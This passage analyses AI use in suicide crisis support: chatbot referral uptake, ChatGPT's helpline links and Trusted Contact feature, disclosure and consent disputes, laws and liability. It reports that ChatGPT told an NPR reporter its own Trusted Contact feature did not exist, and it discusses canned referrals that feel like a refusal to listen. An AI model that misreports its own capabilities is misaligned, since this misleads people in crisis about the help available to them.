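The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), and the results rule out a benefit larger than about 4 percentage points. When everyone assigned is counted, including those who dropped out, the figures are 20 percent for the tailored message and 23.5 percent for general advice, so dropout does not hide a benefit. People who read the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the line later, but the trial did not check whether they did.

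In both groups, a third of people with little motivation used the link, which may be the more useful result. Van der Burgt and colleagues had no group without a link, so they can't show that the link caused this. Still, the usual figure is under 10 percent, which suggests that showing people a direct link at the right moment matters more than the wording around it. Some people who used the link may also have left before a counselor answered.

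Ajmani and colleagues found much lower uptake after conversations with AI. In mid-2025 they surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line afterward, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. More than half had never tried a crisis line. One person said they got frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling.

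A result of zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. The sample may also understate uptake among people in the greatest danger, because only four respondents said they had used the chatbot while actively suicidal. A person with health anxiety or a broken relationship may reasonably decide not to call a suicide line.

After the conversation, 20 percent of respondents sought professional care, 18 percent talked to a friend or relative, and 22 percent used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested. The respondents chose to answer a long survey about AI, and most had been satisfied with the chatbot, so these figures are probably higher than among users in general. The survey also had no comparison group to show what respondents would have done without the chatbot.

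No published figures appear to show how many people who see a chatbot's crisis banner go on to reach a counselor. The systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies that follow up with people to learn how chatbots' responses affect them. Companies could count how many people open a link, and a crisis line could record how many arrive through it and how many get an answer, without either sharing names.

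### Refer immediately or prepare the person first

The Jed Foundation, a US nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, wants AI to bring in human help as soon as it detects acute distress. The foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks for a "warm hand-off" to a service such as 988 or Crisis Text Line. It also asks that software interrupt and redirect young people every time they raise methods of self-harm. The case for bringing in a human immediately is strongest when someone may act within minutes, and software can't reliably identify those people.

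Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that many referrals protect the company more than the person. They say that a standard message with a phone number can feel like a refusal to listen, and that a teenager who has just spoken about their distress for the first time may not try again. They also note that some people have had bad experiences with crisis lines or have nobody else available.

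Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots act like teachers or religious leaders who have trained to help people in crisis. These helpers ask directly about risk, stay with the person during the referral and work out a next step the person is willing to take. For example, a chatbot could let someone rehearse a call to a crisis line. It should still be open about what it cannot do and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the person objects. They want stricter limits for younger children.

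The survey of 53 people supports this proposal but isn't independent confirmation, because mostly the same researchers worked on both papers. Seven of the 14 people who wrote the proposal work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot. One of its suggestions is legal protection for developers who follow design guidelines. Companies would benefit from the proposal, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

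The Jed Foundation asks for a warm handover, and Kaveladze and colleagues object mainly to a cold one, so their positions are fairly close. They disagree mainly about delay. A longer conversation could give a frightened person the confidence to call, or it could soothe them enough that they put off calling while still in danger. The Dutch trial found that a few sentences of preparation did not increase immediate contact, but it did not test a longer conversation.

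Until someone tests this, the safest compromise depends on urgency. If a person says an attempt is under way or about to happen, the software should start connecting them at once and keep talking only until a human takes over. In less urgent cases, it should ask about suicide, clearly offer a counselor once, and continue the conversation if the person declines. It should repeat the offer when something changes, such as when the person mentions a plan, and otherwise leave the button visible.

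A trial could compare this approach with a chatbot that gives the referral and ends the conversation. If 10 percent of people normally reached a counselor within a day, it would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 13 percent. ChatGPT has far more eligible conversations than that every day. Researchers would also need to ask people about their safety afterward, since a chatbot could reduce calls to crisis lines either by helping people or by keeping them talking to it.

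### A phone number, a live transfer or a counselor in the chat

ChatGPT currently uses the simplest kind of connection. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the company worked with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines, to show people services in their own country that they can reach with one click. According to eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora*, the crisis lines are separate from OpenAI, and their counselors cannot see the person's OpenAI account.

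| | Phone number or link | Live transfer | Counselor joins the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Leave the chat and start again with a stranger | Agree, then wait for a connection | Agree and keep typing |
| What the counselor can know at the start | Nothing | A summary, with the person's consent | The conversation, with the person's consent |
| What the software can detect | At most, that the person opened the link | Whether a counselor answered | Whether a counselor replied |
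| What the service needs | An up-to-date directory | An agreement with a crisis line that has staff free | Counselors who work in the same system |

Giving someone a phone number or link works anywhere and leaves them in control. It also takes the most effort from the person, who may have chosen a chatbot because it took little. In the survey, a third of respondents had turned to AI partly because they feared that people would judge them, and a quarter because they did not want to be a burden. Having to phone someone brings back that fear, so a chatbot should first offer a text or chat service to a person who is already typing.

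A live transfer spares the person the effort of starting again. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which adolescents with depression or anxiety engaged with care more often after a warm handover than after an electronic referral. The adolescents were patients at a clinic with mental health staff on site, so one professional could introduce them to another. A chatbot can only imitate that introduction, and the imitation may be less effective.

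Live transfers could also overwhelm crisis lines. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people OpenAI counts each week accepted a transfer, crisis lines worldwide would receive 120,000 more contacts a week, not far below 988's entire weekly volume. An AI company should therefore agree on the number of transfers with the lines in advance and help pay for the extra counselors.

The best option for a crisis line's own chatbot is to have a counselor join the chat, because the counselors and the software belong to the same service. The software should announce the counselor by name and then stop replying, so that the person always knows who is writing.

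The main failure in passing on information is making the person repeat a painful account. Sending too much is also a failure, since a long chat history may contain months of private matters that a counselor doesn't need. A short note that the person can read and correct before it is sent avoids both. It should quote their own words about suicide, list the safety questions the software has asked, and give a location only if the person agrees. It should leave out any risk score, which could influence counselors before they have asked about suicide themselves. In an emergency, the transfer should go ahead without waiting for the note.

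### Alerting someone the person knows

ChatGPT can also contact a friend or relative. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began introducing an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which extends to adults the alerts that parents could already receive about a teenager's linked account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
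2. That person has a week to accept the invitation, or the feature stays off.
3. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained reviewers read the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message asking them to check in, without any of the chat.

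Human review is a sensible safeguard because many flags would be wrong, but it makes the feature too slow to help someone who is about to act.

The first obstacle is that few people may know the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked, ChatGPT at first replied that it could find no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature was also unavailable in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

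Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the feature and found it simple to set up, though she thought the steps might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups her team held, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose someone in advance, while thinking clearly. That is a strong argument for showing the option when people open an account, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

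The feature may still miss the most isolated people. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. They may be unwilling to name anyone. Others may name someone and later avoid the subject with ChatGPT because they don't want that person to know, much as callers stay silent for fear of the police.

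### When nobody answers

Each kind of connection can end without a response. Crisis lines miss some calls, a friend may be asleep, and OpenAI's published steps end when it sends the notification. Someone who already feels like a burden may take an unanswered call as proof of it.

A chatbot that only displays a phone number can't detect a failed call, but it could invite the person to come back and say whether they got through. If they didn't, it could offer a text service or another line.

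During a live transfer, the software should give an honest estimate of the wait and keep the chat open until a counselor replies. If nobody answers, the transfer could move to a backup center, as unanswered calls to 988 do. If nobody answers there either, the software can ask again whether the person is safe, help them think of somebody nearby who could help, and offer a call from a counselor the next day. It should also alert a supervisor at the crisis line, who can interrupt a less urgent conversation to free a counselor if the person has described a suicide attempt in progress.

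## What callers are told, and who is responsible

Callers can see when a counselor takes over from a chatbot, but most of the AI on a crisis line is harder to notice. Someone who texts a line can't tell whether software moved them up the queue, scored their risk or drafted the reply they are reading. Crisis lines therefore have to decide how much to tell people, and the right amount depends partly on how callers react when they learn or guess that AI is involved.

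### What callers say they want

The largest survey on the subject concerns Lifeline, Australia's national crisis line. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* reports phone interviews with 1,300 adults in late 2019 and a later online survey of 553 people who had contacted Lifeline. In both groups, about a third opposed using AI to collect information about callers in order to tailor the service, and about a fifth supported it. Roughly half said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it did this.

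The question behind that last figure, which is often cited as evidence against chatbots, described a milder use of AI. The researchers told participants that a real person always answers at Lifeline, and gave the example of AI that monitors callers to measure their distress. Many people still answered as though Lifeline planned to replace its counselors. Of the 795 who explained their reluctance, about 70 percent wanted to speak to a real person. A crisis line that says it uses AI without explaining how may lose callers who wrongly assume it is replacing its counselors.

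Other participants understood the idea well and still disliked it. One woman feared that software that detected distress would set off an alert and bring the police. Another worried that the information would be used to favor some callers over others, as triage does. Better messaging won't answer these objections. A crisis line has to decide whether software may trigger a dispatch, and then tell callers what it decided.

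The survey measured intentions rather than behavior and predates ChatGPT. The odds of being put off were about one and a half times as high for people aged 35 and over as for younger adults, so attitudes may have softened as AI became familiar. Lifeline Australia's *Our promise* nonetheless guarantees that real people provide all its crisis support, including text and chat.

Recent interviews with younger people found similar views. In *I Don’t Trust AI*, college-aged counseling clients commonly accepted AI for scheduling and basic notes, but wanted human judgment in a crisis and expected counselors to ask for their consent. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* concerns supportive messages that services send to people at risk of suicide. Some participants welcomed faster replies from AI. One said that being deceived about the use of AI would feel like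 finding a cardboard cutout in place of the expected person.

### What workers at a text line expect

Volunteers see reactions that surveys don't record. Greaves and Colucci (2025), in *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, interviewed 13 people at Shout, a British text line, in May 2024 and asked them to imagine an "artificial volunteer" that would hold the whole conversation.

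Some interviewees thought a bot could make a texter feel rejected. One expected texters to ask why somebody else got a person and they got a machine, when many already believe they aren't good enough to talk to anyone. This is a problem for any plan to offer software only to people facing a long wait. The crisis line would need to present the software as a choice and say plainly that the person keeps their place in the queue. Another volunteer thought that some texters hold on because they don't want to let down the person at the other end, and doubted that a computer could create that bond.

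The interviewees also saw advantages. Texters often apologize for burdening a volunteer, and they might not feel they were burdening software. A worker who reads other volunteers' conversations said those volunteers often assume what a texter wants without asking, whereas an AI might ask every time. But the chatbots that Bentley's team tested were no better, often failing to ask about suicidal thoughts.

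Several interviewees thought that people who fear the police would speak more freely to software. But interviewees also wanted the software to alert a human when someone was in serious danger, and a service that does this can't promise callers that what they say will stay with the software.

The 13 had answered an internal advertisement and were discussing something that did not exist at Shout. Their views help identify risks but can't show how many texters would react in these ways.

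### Suspicion where there was no AI

Nearly all Shout volunteers have had a texter ask whether they are a robot, according to Greaves and Colucci. Shah and colleagues used an LLM to search 75,777 conversations from May 2024 to March 2025 on the Indian WhatsApp line with the copilot. Counselors had no AI assistance in any of these conversations, but the LLM found 1,157 (1.5 percent) in which the client suspected AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

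Of those 1,157 clients, 250 (about 22 percent) explicitly said they wanted a human, and two said they would prefer AI. Most of the others just asked whether they were talking to an AI. More than two-thirds of the suspicions arose in the first half of the conversation. The most common triggers were unanswered questions, repeated phrases, impersonal replies and slow responses, all of which can also come from an overworked human following a script.

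Some of the suspicion may have come from the automated messages that open many of the line's conversations, which clients could have mistaken for the counselor's. Shah and colleagues also accept that a few counselors may have secretly used outside AI tools. The share was highest in March 2025, the month the line introduced its copilot, although the study covers only conversations without it.

Reassuring clients seems to have worked better than avoiding their question. In 975 cases the counselor reassured the client, for instance by saying that they were human. About 55 percent of these clients became less suspicious, and another 28 percent moved on. In the other 182 cases, the counselor steered back to the client's problem without answering, and just over half of those clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Counselors may have avoided the question more often with clients who were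 already angry, so the answer may not explain all of the difference.

A copilot makes that reassurance harder to give, because a counselor who has just sent an AI-drafted message can't honestly say the conversation involves no AI. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* reports that some counselors on the same line used the copilot less after clients asked whether they were AI. One felt inauthentic because the sentences weren't their own. A truthful answer might be, "I'm a person, and I sometimes use software that suggests wording." No study has tested whether this answer calms people as well as a flat denial does.

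AI that callers never see can still affect their trust, because it changes what a counselor can truthfully tell them. It also gives callers on other lines a reason to doubt counselors who use no AI. Neville describes whether to disclose AI use as a dilemma, since disclosing it can reduce trust, but concealing it does more harm if people find out.

### Two disputes over consent

The first dispute concerned Koko's use of GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Critics, including Neville, objected that Koko had not obtained informed consent. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, replied that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 directly, that helpers could choose whether to use its suggestions, and that people knew about the feature while it was live. Koko had already withdrawn the feature.

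Even if Morris is right about what people knew, knowing that a platform has an AI feature is different from agreeing to take part in a comparison of AI and human messages. Koko could have asked people before the test and still learned most of what it wanted to know. It needed to keep them uninformed only to learn how people rate AI messages that they believe are human.

The second dispute was about Crisis Text Line sharing anonymized conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that made customer service software. Crisis Text Line's founder had also started Loris, and Crisis Text Line held a stake in it. According to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*, people had to consent to this sharing before they could speak to a counselor.

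After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, privacy experts questioned whether texters understood what they had agreed to, and whether anyone can fully anonymize such conversations. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said that a nonprofit crossed an ethical line when it commercialized the data rather than just using it to help other people. Crisis Text Line answered that the relationship had always been public and that it shared no identifying information. Neville adds that Crisis Text Line did not sell the data but expected a share of Loris's profits to help fund its work.

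The answer didn't satisfy critics. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the service to end the arrangement. The service ended it that evening and asked Loris to delete the data.

Making consent a condition of help left texters with no real choice, since someone in crisis is unlikely to refuse help over a data clause. King's distinction would also be hard to apply if a vendor trained a copilot on one crisis line's conversations and sold it to other lines, which is commercial but also helps people in crisis. A line could handle this by asking permission after the conversation, in a separate question that doesn't affect the help the person receives.

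A line can't ask a suicidal person to approve software that runs during every conversation, such as its queueing system. It can tell them in one sentence of its automated greeting that a trained person will reply and that software helps put urgent messages first, with a link to a fuller explanation. The line could randomly assign people to two truthful versions of the greeting and compare how many leave. If 15 percent normally leave, it would need about 5,300 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 17 percent. A service the size of Crisis Text Line reaches that many in three days.

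### Laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

The United States has no comprehensive federal rules on AI in mental health care, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, so the law depends on the state. Few state laws were written with crisis lines in mind.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025 and aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) explains that licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor lists the maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation.

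It is unclear whether the act applies to crisis lines. Its definition of therapy covers services that improve someone's mental health, which could include a crisis conversation, but the act exempts peer support, and most volunteers hold no license. A chatbot that talked to callers would carry the greatest legal risk. A line staffed by licensed social workers, like SafeUT, might have to do without software that detects distress, while a volunteer line could keep it, even though the licensed counselors are better qualified to question the software's output.

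New York and California regulate the chatbots that people may turn to instead of a crisis line. New York's law covers AI companions, which Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, describes as systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation. Since November 5, 2025, the law has required operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a service such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

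California's SB 243, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires a similar protocol and makes operators publish it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, which should produce the first public counts. The counts will not show how many people then reached a counselor.

Both laws apply to a crisis line only if it runs a chatbot that counts as a companion. A chatbot that holds one conversation while someone waits probably doesn't count, but one that checks in on the same person every week and remembers what they said might. Neither law deals with triage, drafts or notes, and an operator can satisfy both by showing someone a phone number, even if nobody answers it.

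### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. Software that does this for the emergency number 112 clearly qualifies. Software that recommends sending an ambulance to a helpline caller probably does too, because it helps decide on a dispatch. Software that sorts a helpline's own queue is a less certain case, since a call to a volunteer listening service may not count as an emergency call.

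Two other high-risk entries could affect helplines. One covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a caller's voice but not the words of a text message. The other covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so it could apply to software that scores every call a paid counselor takes. The list does not include drafting replies or simulating callers for practice.

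The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and guard against automation bias. Organizations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A helpline buying such software should write the duties into its contract now, because replacing a system later costs more than specifying it well at the start.

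### Guidance for crisis lines

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025), which sets the rules for new centers in the 988 network, limits the use of AI without mentioning it. Centers may not use an automated attendant to manage incoming calls, and they may not sort callers by risk to cope with high demand. A center that added its own triage model would seem to break the second rule, even though the network has its own triage process for texts.

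The same standards forbid sharing identifying information outside the network without the caller's consent. That rule might not have prevented the Loris arrangement, because Crisis Text Line removed identifying details before sharing the conversations. A rule that also covered anonymized conversations would close the gap. Under a SAMHSA funding notice, the next organization to run the network is responsible for building trust with callers and ensuring transparency, so it would be a natural choice to write such a rule.

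International guidance is newer and mostly concerns chatbots that other companies run. Child Helpline International (2026), a network of more than 150 child helplines, advises members to be open about their own use of AI and to answer honestly when a child asks whether they are talking to a bot. It considers AI bots unsuitable for anyone who feels suicidal. It also recommends asking children, where appropriate, whether they have talked to an AI about their problem and whether the AI gave them harmful instructions.

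Child Helpline International acknowledges in *Reflections from Rome* that many of its members already use AI to support counseling and triage. One line about openness gives them little help in choosing a threshold or checking drafts, but in countries without relevant laws it may be the only framework they have. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, the International Association for Suicide Prevention has a taskforce that is developing guidance for governments and practitioners.

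The table sets out how these rules seem to apply. Regulators have not confirmed the uncertain cases.

| Rule | Tasks it seems to reach | Tasks it seems to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Chatbot replies, if they count as therapy; detecting distress, for licensed counselors | Ordering the queue; training |
| New York and California chatbot laws | Referral to a crisis line by companion chatbots | Ordering the queue; drafts; notes; supervision |
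| EU AI Act | Recommending dispatch; perhaps ordering the queue; detecting emotion in a voice; scoring paid staff | Drafts; simulated callers |
| 988 Lifeline standards | Answering calls; sorting by risk within a center | Drafts; notes; scoring staff |
| Child Helpline International guidance | Chatbot replies to suicidal children; telling callers about AI | Thresholds; checking drafts and notes |

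The largest gap in these rules is that none of them requires anyone to check the quality of reply drafts, which can reach more callers than any other use of AI on a line.

### Who answers for a missed flag

None of these rules fully settles who is responsible when AI contributes to harm. Suppose a texter hints at suicide, the triage model doesn't flag the message, and the texter stops waiting after 20 minutes. No counselor saw the message, so nobody on shift made a mistake. The model may not have malfunctioned either, since it will miss some high-risk people even when it works as expected.

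This person was left waiting because of the chosen threshold and the lack of a maximum wait. The line's clinical leaders should answer for both decisions. The vendor should answer if the model performed worse than promised, or if the vendor changed the software without telling the line, as NEDA said happened with Tessa. Contracts should state the model's expected sensitivity on the line's own callers, because without that figure a charity can't show that the product fell short.

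### Who answers for a bad draft

The counselor who sends an AI-drafted reply is the obvious person to hold responsible for it. The Indian copilot follows this principle, leaving clinical judgment and responsibility with the counselor. This is fair only if the counselor had a real chance to notice the problem, which an overloaded counselor may not have.

Suppose a volunteer with three open chats sends a warm message, drafted by an AI copilot, that ends the conversation with someone who is alone and at risk. The volunteer should have read the draft more carefully. But if the crisis line raised its limit from two chats to three after buying the copilot, it created the conditions for the mistake and bears most of the responsibility. The vendor shares responsibility if it knew that its drafts tended to end conversations too early and didn't warn the line.

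In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects a nonprofit's volunteers, but not the nonprofit itself, from liability for ordinary negligence. 988 Lifeline requires its centers to carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, covering directors, officers, staff and volunteers. That list doesn't include software, so a center should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm from a missed flag or an AI-written draft. It should also check the vendor's contract, since software companies often cap their liability at the fees they have received.

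Counselors may also take the blame because of how lines keep records. When a 988 center receives a complaint, or learns of a serious event after a contact, it has to review the transcript, any recording and the documentation. The transcript shows what the counselor sent, but not whether a copilot drafted it or whether the risk model flagged a risk. The line needs to store the draft, any flags, the threshold and the model version with the transcript, or reviewers will tend to treat the software's errors as the counselor's.

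Volunteers at Shout told Greaves and Colucci that they rely on supervisors to catch what they miss. Software needs the same kind of supervision from a named senior clinician who approves each model and threshold, can switch the system off, and signs the review when the software has contributed to harm. Child Helpline International suggests that each helpline appoint one person to handle queries about AI and set out steps for reporting harmful chatbot output and seeking redress. Callers who object to the line's own software could take their objections to that person.

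A fault in a vendor's model is likely to affect every line that uses it, but a center's review normally covers only its own callers. The 988 network's administrator already helps review complaints. It could also require centers to report serious software errors, then alert every other center that uses the same product so that they don't have to discover the fault through their own callers.
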